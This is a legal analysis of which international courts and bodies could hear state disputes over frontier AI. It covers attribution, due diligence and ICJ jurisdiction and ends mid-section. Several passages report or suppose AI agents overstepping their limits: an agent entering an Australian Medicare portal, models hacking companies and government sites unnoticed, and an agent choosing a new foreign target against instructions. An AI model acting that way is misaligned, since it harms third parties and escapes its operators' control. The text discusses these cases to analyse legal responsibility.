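# Choosing an international forum for disputes over frontier AI training and deployment

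## What a dispute over frontier AI is, and which bodies could hear it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A handful of firms, most of them in the United States and China, make these models, but the models affect people in almost every country, which gives governments grounds for disputes. No international court or agency exists specifically for these disputes, so a government with a complaint has to look for a forum among bodies that states founded for other purposes. A forum is any body where a state can raise a dispute: a court, an arbitral tribunal (a panel of judges chosen by the parties), a political body such as the UN Security Council, a technical agency, or a standing dialogue between governments.

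### Training and deployment

Training produces a model. A developer runs very large amounts of text, images and computer code through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a program changes those numbers step by step until the network predicts the data well. Further training on scored tasks teaches the network to follow instructions or write software. A frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The legally important facts are that the run takes place on some state's territory, under that state's laws, and that outsiders see very little of it. A training dispute is a dispute over how, where or whether a developer trains a frontier model, or over the chips that the run needs.

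Deployment begins when a model starts operating outside its developer's own systems. People may use it through a chat application, or a company may run it as an agent, a system that pursues a goal by browsing websites, running code and logging in to accounts with little supervision. An agent on a server in one country can act on a computer in another within seconds. A deployment dispute concerns what a model does, or may do, at this stage, including during tests that reach other people's computers. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that most governments feel the need for accountability most strongly at deployment, especially when they know little about how developers build the systems. Few governments know much about this. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a small number of private companies make many of the decisions about what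 to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

### What states can quarrel about

It helps to sort disputes by what the two sides contest:

- A rival's training run. One government learns that a company abroad has begun to train a model which it thinks nobody could control, and demands a halt.
- Access to chips. China objects to the US export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips from its companies.
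- Harm done abroad by an AI agent. A company's agent gets into computers in another state, as an OpenAI agent did with an Australian Medicare portal.
- Exclusion of a foreign model from a market. A government orders app stores to remove a foreign chatbot on security grounds, and the developer's home state calls the order protectionism.
- Breach of an AI agreement. Two states promise to cap the size of training runs, and one accuses the other of hiding a data centre.

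Disputes over a rival's training run or over chips concern training, while disputes over harm caused by AI agents or exclusion from a market concern deployment. A dispute over a breached agreement could concern either. It is also the most hypothetical dispute on the list, because governments have so far made very few binding commitments about frontier AI. The most detailed description of such a dispute is in a proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which an Executive Council would decide whether the agreement had been violated and could require extra monitoring or make a state give up AI hardware.

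The kind of claim largely determines which law applies, and the law in turn points to a forum. For example, a state that describes chip controls as a trade restriction would take the complaint to a trade tribunal, but if it describes the same controls as a threat to peace, it would go to the Security Council.

Disputes between companies go to national courts or commercial arbitration, not international forums. Most suits by citizens also go to national courts, however large the stakes. In *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, for example, UA.News reports that four nonprofit organisations have asked a San Francisco court to suspend the training and deployment of next-generation models at five companies. A company's grievance can become an international case if its home state takes up the claim as its own, or if an investment treaty allows the company to sue a foreign government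 directly. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) describes an investment treaty claim in which the Chinese owner of a Dutch chipmaker seeks up to $8 billion from the Netherlands.

### Legal disputes and political disagreements

International courts hear legal disputes, a term that judges have defined technically. In the *Mavrommatis* case of 1924, the Permanent Court of International Justice called a dispute "a disagreement on a point of law or fact". Its successor, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, added that one party must positively oppose the other's claim, and that the two must hold clearly opposite views on whether a state has performed an obligation. Tamada finds that the Court still uses these formulas unchanged. A legal dispute therefore requires one state to claim that another has failed to meet an obligation owed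 to it under international law, and the other to deny the claim. If a government publicly calls a rival's AI programme reckless but doesn't allege that the rival has broken any law, the disagreement is political.

The International Court of Justice can dismiss a case because no dispute existed when it was filed. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom there over an alleged failure to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) records that the judges split eight to eight and that the President's casting vote ended the case on this ground. The lawsuit itself could not create the dispute. A dispute would have existed only if the United Kingdom had known, or could not have failed to know, that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of a breach, and the Court found that the evidence did not show this. In 2013 the Marshall Islands'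 foreign minister had urged all nuclear states to intensify their efforts, which the Court read as an appeal, not an accusation. At a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, the Marshall Islands did allege a breach of legal obligations, but the United Kingdom did not attend, and the statement did not identify any British conduct. Votes on General Assembly resolutions proved little because a single resolution can contain many propositions.

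Vice-President Yusuf dissented, calling this awareness test a new and subjective condition that the Court's earlier judgments do not support. Half the judges voted as he did, so the test may not last in its strict form, but a government's legal adviser would be rash to count on that.

Frontier AI is a close parallel because a few powers run a programme that other states regard as a danger to everyone, and most of the criticism comes in speeches. A speech urging "all AI powers" to slow down would probably not be enough to base a case on. A diplomatic note would be a much stronger basis if it named the state, the training run or agent, the obligation and the breach, and left time for an answer. The Court does not require a formal protest, and it may infer opposition from a state's silence when a claim calls for a reply.

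A state bringing a claim over frontier AI will find it hard to identify a legal obligation that has been breached. Chesterman describes international responses to AI as overwhelmingly non-binding, and cites a 2024 UN estimate that seven states had joined all seven of the most important initiatives and a hundred had joined none. A claimant will usually have to rely on older, more general rules, such as a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to its neighbours. If no rule applies, the dispute remains political, and only a forum that can act without a legal claim can help.

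### What it can mean to hear a dispute

Article 33 of the United Nations Charter requires states whose dispute could endanger international peace to first seek a settlement by peaceful means of their choice, such as negotiation, enquiry, mediation, arbitration or court proceedings. These procedures lead to very different outcomes.

A court case ends with a binding judgment. At the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, the loser cannot appeal, and the judgment binds only the parties and only in that case, under Articles 59 and 60 of the Court's Statute. A judgment against one AI power would therefore leave the others free to continue the same conduct. The Court can also indicate provisional measures, which are interim steps to protect either side's rights while the case runs. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which can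 choose whether to act.

Arbitration also yields a binding decision, but from a tribunal that the parties set up themselves. Two states commonly do this through a special agreement that defines the dispute and refers it to the tribunal (Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC), 2023). Trade and investment treaties have their own procedures, including World Trade Organization (WTO) panels.

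An advisory opinion is the ICJ's non-binding answer to a legal question. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask any legal question; other UN organs and specialised agencies may ask about their own field once the General Assembly has authorised them. A state cannot request an opinion on its own. It has to win a vote in one of these bodies, which then decides what to do with the answer.

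The Security Council is the only political body that can give orders, while the General Assembly can only recommend. The Council, which took up AI at a meeting in September 2026, can investigate a dispute and propose terms of settlement under Chapter VI of the UN Charter. Under Chapter VII, once it finds a threat to the peace, it can impose measures that all UN members must carry out, such as cutting economic relations. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such an order, even one that concerns their own conduct. But when the Council votes under Chapter VI, a party to the dispute must abstain.

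Technical fact-finding establishes what happened but doesn't decide who is in the right. Inspectors might establish, for example, whether a data centre held more chips than its owner declared. The ICJ can commission an enquiry or expert opinion of this kind at any stage of a case. Scientific panels have a more general role. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new bodies, describes their function as building a shared base of knowledge and assigns enforcement of standards to a separate type of institution. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is tasked with supplying evidence for policy, so it would offer a state with a complaint against another little more than background information.

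Consultation requires the least of the parties. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry gave much the same account of both. Neither government mentioned any power to decide who is right. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share.

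### The order of questions

A legal adviser can test any forum by asking seven questions in turn.

1. What is the claim? The state has to identify the conduct it objects to and, if it wants a court, the rule that the conduct breaks.
2. Who may bring it, and against whom? Standing is a party's legal entitlement to bring a given claim. Only states can be parties before the ICJ, so a government with a complaint about a company's model must aim it at a state, and show that this state has to answer for what happened.
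3. Has the respondent consented? Jurisdiction is a forum's legal power to decide a given dispute between given parties, and in international courts it rests on consent, the agreement of each state to let the forum decide. The International Court of Justice's *The Court at a glance (flyer)* lists the ways to give it: a special agreement for one dispute, a clause in a treaty (over 300 treaties have one), or a general declaration towards other states that have made one too, often with exceptions.
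4. Does the mandate cover it? A mandate consists of the subjects and powers that a body's founding text gives it. A trade tribunal may rule on a ban on foreign chatbots, but the safety of a training run is not its business.
5. Are the states that matter members? In a frontier AI dispute these are usually the developer's home state and the states that control the supply of chips.
6. What can the body order? The answer runs from a halt to a training run down to nothing at all.
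7. How fast? The Marshall Islands waited more than two years to learn that the ICJ would not hear its case. The drafters of the superintelligence agreement want rulings within hours or days, because they doubt that states would otherwise wait before acting on their own.

Lack of standing, consent or mandate closes a forum outright. Membership, powers and speed decide whether an open forum is worth the trouble.

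Where several forums are open, a state can go forum shopping, choosing the one most likely to favour it. The Charter permits this, since Article 95 lets states take their differences to tribunals other than the ICJ. In a dispute over frontier AI, the claimant may have few forums to choose from, because the third question rules out so many. The respondent can also forum shop, by refusing to go to court and offering talks instead.

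The table lists the main candidates. "Binding" refers to legal force, which does not guarantee that a state will comply.

| Forum | Binding force | Who may appear | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ, judgment | Binding on the parties, in that case only | States | UN Charter and ICJ Statute, plus the consent of both sides |
| ICJ, advisory opinion | None | UN bodies with the right to ask; states may submit statements | UN Charter and ICJ Statute |
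| Arbitration between states | Binding on the parties | The states that agreed to it | Special agreement or treaty clause |
| WTO panel | Binding once WTO members adopt the panel's report | WTO members | WTO agreements |
| Investment tribunal | Binding on the parties | A foreign investor against the host state | Investment treaty |
| Security Council, Chapter VI | Recommendation | Any UN member may raise a dispute | UN Charter |
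| Security Council, Chapter VII | Binding on all UN members | Any UN member may raise a dispute; only the Council's 15 members vote | UN Charter |
| General Assembly | Recommendation | Any UN member | UN Charter |
| Executive Council of an AI agreement (proposal only) | Binding measures against a violator | Parties to the agreement | The agreement itself |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | The two governments | Understanding between the two leaders |

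## Who can bring a claim, and against whom

Private companies make and run frontier models, but international law mostly binds states, and only states can be parties to cases before the ICJ. A victim can sue a developer in a national court, though a judgment against a company doesn't settle a dispute between governments. Support for such suits is growing. According to Toyo Keizai's *深刻さを増すハッキング…AIの暴走で急浮上するオープンAIやアンソロピックの"法的責任"*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, all think AI companies should be legally liable when their systems run out of control, although courts have hardly ruled on the question yet.

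A government that wants an international forum can bring another state into the case in two ways. It can argue that the laboratory's conduct legally counts as the conduct of the laboratory's home state (attribution), or that the home state broke its own duty by failing to restrain the laboratory.

### When a laboratory's conduct counts as a state's

The rules of attribution are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. The Commission explains in its commentary that a state does not answer for conduct that none of the attribution rules covers, unless it has promised to. Four of these rules matter for AI laboratories.

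Under Article 4, anything a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. Ministries, armies and town councils are all organs, and their commercial acts count too. The rule also covers the parts of a federation. In 1999, when Arizona was about to execute a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, the ICJ held that Arizona's governor had to act in line with US international commitments. The United States would likewise be responsible for the official acts of a Californian AI regulator.

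Article 5 covers private companies and other bodies outside the state's structure to which the law has given some governmental authority. In the Commission's example, a railway company has police powers, and the state is responsible for how the company uses them but not for its other activities, such as selling tickets.

Article 8 covers private conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), over American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this support made the United States responsible for everything the contras did. The ICJ held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but required proof of "effective control" over the particular operations in which the contras committed abuses before it would hold the United States responsible for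 those abuses. Supplying money and weapons was not enough, even though the contras depended heavily on them.

In the 1999 *Tadić* case, the appeals judges of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test, which asked whether a state had "overall control" of an armed force, meaning that it helped to plan and supervise military operations as well as paying for them. The Commission points out that this tribunal tried individuals and was deciding which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible. The ICJ kept to the stricter effective control test in its 2007 Bosnian genocide judgment, so a government suing there over an AI company should prepare to meet it.

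Article 11 applies when a state later adopts private conduct as its own. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ did not regard the initial seizure as an act of Iran, but it held that the continuing occupation became one once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to prolong it. A government that merely defended its laboratory after an incident would probably not meet this test. The case for adoption would be much stronger if the government kept and used the access that the laboratory's agent had gained to a foreign network.

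None of these rules covers a private laboratory that trains and sells models on its own account. An operating licence doesn't help the claimant, because Article 5 requires a grant of public authority, not just permission to do business. Subsidies and cheap electricity don't help either, because the Court found even extensive American support insufficient in *Nicaragua*.

When a laboratory works under government contract, whether the state is responsible depends on who acts and in what role. If an army runs a purchased model in its own operations, the army's conduct is attributable to the state under Article 4, whoever built the model. If the laboratory probes a foreign network because a ministry told it to, that conduct is attributable to the state under Article 8. If the law lets the laboratory decide visa applications, those decisions are attributable under Article 5. The laboratory's other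 conduct is private and not attributable to the state.

A government contract does not necessarily give a state effective control over an AI developer, as a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, recount that the department wanted to be able to use the company's technology for any lawful purpose. The two sides could not agree on mass surveillance of US citizens or on lethal weapons that operate without human control. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company is challenging this in court. Because Anthropic could refuse the department's terms and take the government to court, it was hardly under the government's effective control. Draft terms for civilian federal contracts would give the government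 an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. These terms would widen what officials can do with a model, and the United States is already responsible for what its officials do, but they would not put officials in charge of the laboratory.

A state is responsible for the conduct of a laboratory that belongs to a ministry or an army, even if its own law denies that the laboratory is a state organ. Attributing a state-owned company's conduct to the state is harder, because international law treats a company as separate from its shareholders. In one case the Commission cites, Iran's state oil company had seized property, but the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct it. In other cases tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to the state, either because the company exercised public powers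 or because the state had used its stake specifically to achieve that result. A claimant would therefore lose if its only evidence of state responsibility was that a government owned shares in an AI company.

To bring a claim, the claimant must know whose AI agent was involved. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal required claimants to "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". This can be difficult when an agent works through rented servers in several countries. Chesterman suggests minimal transparency rules that would keep every AI system traceable to a person, company or state. But national rules are diverging, which in Oweke's view makes it harder for governments and companies to apply shared rules on attribution when harm crosses borders.

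### An agent that disobeys

Toyo Keizai reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers hacked companies without the developers noticing, and also interfered with government websites. The attacks came to light from July 2026 onwards. If a state had been running such an agent, could it escape responsibility because the agent had acted against instructions?

A state could not disown an AI agent's conduct if the agent's operator was a state organ. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state answers for organs that exceed their authority or disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status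 and used the means that came with it. The simplest legal treatment of an AI agent is to regard it as equipment rather than as an officer, so that whatever it does is the conduct of the unit that runs it, such as a military unit that launched it from its own servers.

Under Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private contractor doesn't generally take on the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. The Commission asks whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Suppose a government hires a laboratory to test the defences of its own ministries, and the laboratory's AI agent breaks into a neighbouring state's tax office. The intrusion looks incidental if the agent got there through a network the two governments share, but it looks like a departure from the mission if the agent chose a new target on its own. If the government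 had effective control of the operation, it is responsible in both cases, even for an act that broke a particular instruction.

Some lawyers doubt that these rules will still work if AI systems become much more autonomous. Jaemin Lee of Seoul National University has argued that AI systems may eventually escape human control to such a degree that it would be problematic to blame an owner who neither knew of their actions nor controlled them. Verfassungsblog (2024) published a reply arguing that direct and indirect attribution under the existing articles can deal with both current and future systems. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) similarly argues that autonomy complicates the responsibility of individuals, which is a separate question from the responsibility of the state. In a newspaper column, *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (2026), Lee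 accepts that accountability is fairly straightforward when AI is a tool that stays within the limits humans set, but he thinks those limits are getting harder to enforce.

Lee's critics have the better argument on attribution, because Article 7 makes states answer for human officials, who can also disobey in ways that nobody predicted. His concern carries more weight on whether the state breached an obligation, which the Commission treats as a separate issue to which ignored instructions may be relevant. If an obligation depends on what a state knew or could reasonably have done, the state may have a defence that it could not have foreseen the agent's act.

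### The home state's own failure

Most frontier developers' conduct can't be attributed to a state, because they are private companies acting for themselves. A claimant can instead accuse the developer's home state of an omission. Attribution is then easy, because the ministry that should have acted is a state organ. Schmid and Erceiş, who compared reports by states on how international law applies in cyberspace, find that attributing omissions is far more straightforward than states seem to realise. The dispute is then about what the state had to do under due diligence, its duty to take reasonable steps to stop activity under its control from seriously harming other states.

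The idea of due diligence first appeared in nineteenth-century practice on neutrality and the protection of foreigners, according to Ridings (2024) in *La diligence due en droit international*, and it supported the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941 on cross-border pollution. Its best-known statement comes from the *Corfu Channel* case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid them, but in 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known of the minefield and gave no warning. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) derives two conditions from the judgment, that the state knew of the potential harm and that reasonable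 action could have prevented or reduced it. A claim over AI also raises the questions of how serious the foreseeable harm must be and which measures count as reasonable.

Knowledge is the hardest of these to prove. The Court warned in *Corfu Channel* that the presence of a danger on a state's territory does not by itself show that the state knew of it. But it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania alone controlled the place where the evidence was. A state complaining about a foreign data centre is in much the same position as Britain was. In the cyber field, a UN group of governmental experts set a narrower test in 2021. Under that test, a state has knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or another party has notified it in good faith, and it has no duty to monitor everything on its networks. A diplomatic note that names the agent and the breach therefore helps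 to establish a dispute and prevents the home state from arguing that it didn't know.

A rule that depends on actual knowledge gives governments a reason not to look for dangers. A state that tests frontier models and requires incident reports learns of dangers that a less careful state could claim to have missed. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, wants it to examine a standard based on what a state "ought to have known". He adds that states with more technological capability should be expected to know more. Under that standard, the United States and China would find it difficult to plead ignorance.

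Capacity matters less for a developer's home state, which can order a company to switch a model off, than for a small country where an agent has merely rented a server. Oyarzábal thinks each state's abilities should count. For the seriousness of the harm, the nearest guide is the Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. They apply to "significant" harm and define risk to include a low probability of disaster, which suits claims about frontier AI. But they cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, which might include a power cut but probably not the theft of a health database.

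The duty to take reasonable measures requires a state to make its best efforts, not to guarantee that no harm occurs. A home state that had required safety tests and ordered a shutdown within hours would have a good defence even if the damage was severe. Nobody has settled what a careful government must require of a frontier developer. A claimant could use the home state's own AI legislation or its companies' published safety policies as a standard.

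Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. UN experts included a version of it in a 2015 report, but called it a voluntary norm. Some states consider it binding, and EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* notes differences between European and Chinese views. Sceptics argue that custom requires consistent practice that states accept as law, and that states which call a rule voluntary show that they don't accept it as law. Supporters reply that *Corfu Channel* laid down a general rule about territory, which nobody has to prove again for each new technology. The supporters' reading seems more natural, but a claimant would be asking judges to adopt it over the objections of states that took care not to commit themselves.

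Lawyers also disagree about what kind of rule due diligence is. Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, writes that scholars used to see it as an obligation in itself but now tend to see it as the standard of care attached to some other obligation. On the newer view, a claimant has to name the underlying obligation, such as the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, and cannot simply plead a lack of diligence. The 2001 articles on state responsibility do not settle the question. The International Law Commission considered due diligence while preparing them but included no provision on it, according to Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*. The Commission took up the subject separately in 2025, with Ridings as its special rapporteur. Its *Due diligence in international law* (2026) lists the outcome as work in progress,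 and the work may take years. Another body, the International Law Association, gave up its own study for lack of a workable method, according to Oyarzábal.

### Risk that has not yet become harm

In *Corfu Channel* and the Tehran case, the damage had already happened. A state that objects to a rival's training run is complaining about harm that may never happen, and the case law is less favorable to such claims. Under the Bosnian genocide judgment, for example, a state's duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as it learns of a serious risk, but the state breaches that duty only if genocide takes place.

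Environmental law offers a better precedent. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken general international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing its effects on the environment, although Nicaragua had not proved any significant harm. By analogy, a state could complain that its rival let a company start a training run without assessing the cross-border risk. No court has extended this duty to AI, but the advantage of such a claim is that the state would need to prove only that the risk was serious enough to call for an assessment, not that the model is dangerous.

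Luo (2026) reaches a similar position by studying hostile AI operations that fall short of the use of force. Luo argues that states should act before damage occurs instead of waiting for liability afterwards. Due diligence would give them a legal duty to do so, which they could meet by overseeing computing power, for instance by making cloud companies check who is renting large numbers of chips. The proposal is modest and workable, but it depends on due diligence binding states in this field, which several states deny.

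*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the bolder argument that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI to reduce the threat of human extinction. The paper accepts that there is no scientific consensus on the size of the threat, but relies on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible. It treats this as a general principle of international law and combines it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them.

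Both halves of this argument can be challenged. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, the ICJ said only that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting the treaty before it. The right to life mainly protects people within a state's own jurisdiction, and it isn't clear that someone in Kenya is within US jurisdiction because a model in Texas might one day harm her. Even if the obligation exists, a government with some AI regulation would say it has complied, and a court would have few standards for judging that claim.

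The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change strengthened the wider case for duties of this kind by saying that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies. Surya Subedi, in an abstract in International Law Reporter's *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states* (2026), thinks the Court has turned due diligence from a fairly soft principle into a powerful standard. Frontier AI is similar in that private firms create a risk that spreads across the world, but a claimant would have no equivalent of the detailed treaties and decades of agreed science that the Court could draw on for climate change.

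Some international lawyers want to fill the gap themselves. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, September 2026) calls for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Koh also belongs to the Oxford Process, a group that plans to take up AI and whose statements on the law of cyber operations have each attracted more than a hundred signatures. Such statements can influence judges, but they do not count as state practice.

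### Who may complain

A claimant also has to show that the broken obligation was owed to it, which is simplest for an injured state. Under Article 42 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is injured if the obligation was owed to it individually, or if the breach of a wider obligation specially affects it. Australia would be the obvious claimant over the OpenAI agent that got into its Medicare portal. If a training run threatened everyone equally, no state would clearly be injured in this sense.

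Diplomatic protection is when a state takes up a company's claim as its own. The state decides whether to do so, and the company must normally have tried the respondent state's courts first. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), Belgium sued Spain over the bankruptcy of an electricity company whose shareholders were mostly Belgian. The ICJ rejected the claim because the company was incorporated in Toronto and was therefore Canadian. Only Canada could have claimed for harm to the company itself, and Canada had stopped pursuing the matter.

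The rule could produce odd results in AI disputes. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's main AI developers, have parent companies registered in the Cayman Islands, a British territory. If another state unlawfully excluded their models, only the United Kingdom could bring the parent companies' claims under a strict application of *Barcelona Traction*. China could still claim for subsidiaries incorporated in China. It could also rely on an exception in the Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection, which covers companies that foreign nationals control and run from abroad, if they do no substantial business where they are registered.

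States that have suffered no harm themselves can sometimes sue too. In *Barcelona Traction*, the ICJ recognised that states owe certain obligations, such as the prohibition of genocide, to the international community as a whole. It applied similar reasoning to a treaty in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), where Senegal was sheltering Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, and had not prosecuted him for torture. The Court held that every party to the Convention against Torture has a common interest in compliance, so Belgium could sue simply as a party. The Gambia relied on this reasoning when it sued Myanmar in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya. Myanmar objected that Bangladesh, which had taken in most of the refugees, was the state specially affected. The Court rejected the objection in 2022 by fifteen votes to one, with Judge Xue Hanqin dissenting.

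These precedents would suit a small state that fears a frontier training run, if it could find a treaty that protects a common interest, covers the conduct and gives a court power to hear the case. No existing treaty clearly meets all three conditions:

- The Genocide Convention sends disputes to the ICJ, but it would apply to AI only if someone used a system with genocidal intent, and both the United States and China have opted out of that clause.
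- The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life on which Druzin and colleagues rely. It contains no clause giving the ICJ jurisdiction, and China has never ratified it.
- The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, provides for arbitration and then the ICJ, unless a state opts out. It requires states to punish people who hack intentionally, which is a poor fit for an agent that nobody told to hack.
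- The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI risks. It largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet in use, and hence most training, and it leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose.
- The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest on substance. Each party must prevent anyone on its territory from developing such weapons, and a state could argue that tolerating a model which gives expert help with them breaks this duty. But the treaty provides for complaints to the Security Council, not to a court.

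A claimant without a suitable treaty would have to argue that customary law already obliges every state to prevent catastrophic AI risk, and that states owe this duty to the whole international community. No court has held this, and the argument would not give the ICJ jurisdiction over a state that has not consented. The Court held in its 1995 *East Timor* judgment that it needs consent even when an obligation is owed to everyone.

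## The International Court of Justice and arbitration between states

The two countries where most frontier developers are based have given the International Court of Justice (ICJ) very little consent to hear cases against them. A legal adviser therefore has to start with how states consent and which states have done so.

### How a state consents

Two states can send an existing dispute to the Court together by special agreement, as Canada and the United States did in 1981 over their sea boundary in the Gulf of Maine. They asked for a chamber of five judges instead of the full Court, and for a technical expert they had both picked. Both accepted the line the chamber drew in 1984. States that have recently agreed to go to court often comply even when they lose. Libya, for example, pulled its troops out of the Aouzou Strip within four months of the Court's 1994 judgment that the territory belonged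 to Chad. But the respondent usually has to sign a special agreement after the dispute has begun, and a government accused of allowing a reckless training run has little reason to do so.

A compromissory clause is a treaty article that sends disputes about that treaty to a named court or tribunal. States consent when they join the treaty, often decades before the dispute, but only to claims that the treaty covers, so claimants are tempted to stretch a treaty to fit their real complaint. In 2022 Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had invaded on the basis of a false accusation of genocide. In 2024 the Court held that it had no power to decide whether the invasion broke the Convention, and agreed to decide only whether Ukraine had committed genocide. A state that tried to fit an AI complaint into an older treaty would run the same risk.

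A state that makes an optional clause declaration accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance towards other states that have done the same. According to the ICJ's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022), it may in principle sue any of those states and must appear if one of them sues it. Karsu's *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Iceland joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 75. That is about 39 per cent of the UN's 193 members. Most declarations contain reservations, which exclude certain disputes or opponents, and a respondent may rely on the claimant's reservations as well as its own. In 1957, for example, Norway defeated a French claim about unpaid loans by invoking a reservation in France's own declaration.

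A state can also file a case without any of these and invite the respondent to consent afterwards. Mali did so in September 2025, when it accused Algeria of shooting down a military drone. The Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025) reports that the Court sent the application to Algeria but did not add it to its list of cases. Respondents seldom accept such an invitation, although France has done so twice.

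### Which AI powers could sue each other

Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force under the optional clause. Russia has never made one. China's Nationalist government made one in 1946, but the People's Republic disowned it in 1972. France ended its declaration in 1974 and the United States gave notice ending its own in 1985, each while a case against it was pending. The United States and China therefore cannot sue or be sued under the optional clause. Australia has a declaration, but it would not help with a claim against the United States over the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal.

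Eleven states give a fair picture of the wider field, because they build advanced models, host large data centres or control part of the chip supply: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Japan, India and the Netherlands. The first five have no declaration. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a UN member and is not a party to the Court's Statute. The other six do have declarations, with these main restrictions:

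| State | What its declaration excludes or requires |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Excludes present and former Commonwealth members; requires six months' written notice |
| Canada | Requires six months' written notice |
| Germany | Excludes disputes over its armed forces abroad; further restrictions since October 2025 |
| Japan | Excludes claimants that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier |
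| India | Excludes present and former Commonwealth members, and disputes over hostilities or self-defence |
| Netherlands | Almost nothing relevant to AI |

The eleven states form 55 possible pairs. In 15 pairs, both states have made a declaration under the optional clause, but the Commonwealth exclusions remove three (the United Kingdom and Canada, the United Kingdom and India, and Canada and India). The optional clause therefore opens the Court to at most 12 pairs, such as Germany and Japan, and none of them includes either leading AI power.

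Even these 12 are less secure than they look. Since August 2023, Canada has required six months' notice of a lawsuit, and it reserves the right to change its reservations with immediate effect, so it can exclude a dispute during the notice period. In *Compulsory in Name Only*, Penny (2026) calls this an effective withdrawal. The British declaration has the same two features, although Langrish, the UK's legal adviser, cites it as proof of support for the Court in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter*. Germany narrowed its declaration after Nicaragua sued it over Gaza, as Marquardt (2026) describes in *Necessitated Negotiations*.

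A few treaties also allow states to bring the United States before the ICJ, including its 1950s commercial treaties with Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands. If the United States blocked chip sales to South Korea, for example, South Korea could claim discrimination under the 1956 treaty, and the United States would probably answer that national security justified the restriction. The United States has no such treaty with the People's Republic of China, which also tends to opt out of ICJ clauses when it joins multilateral treaties.

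### Orders while the case is running

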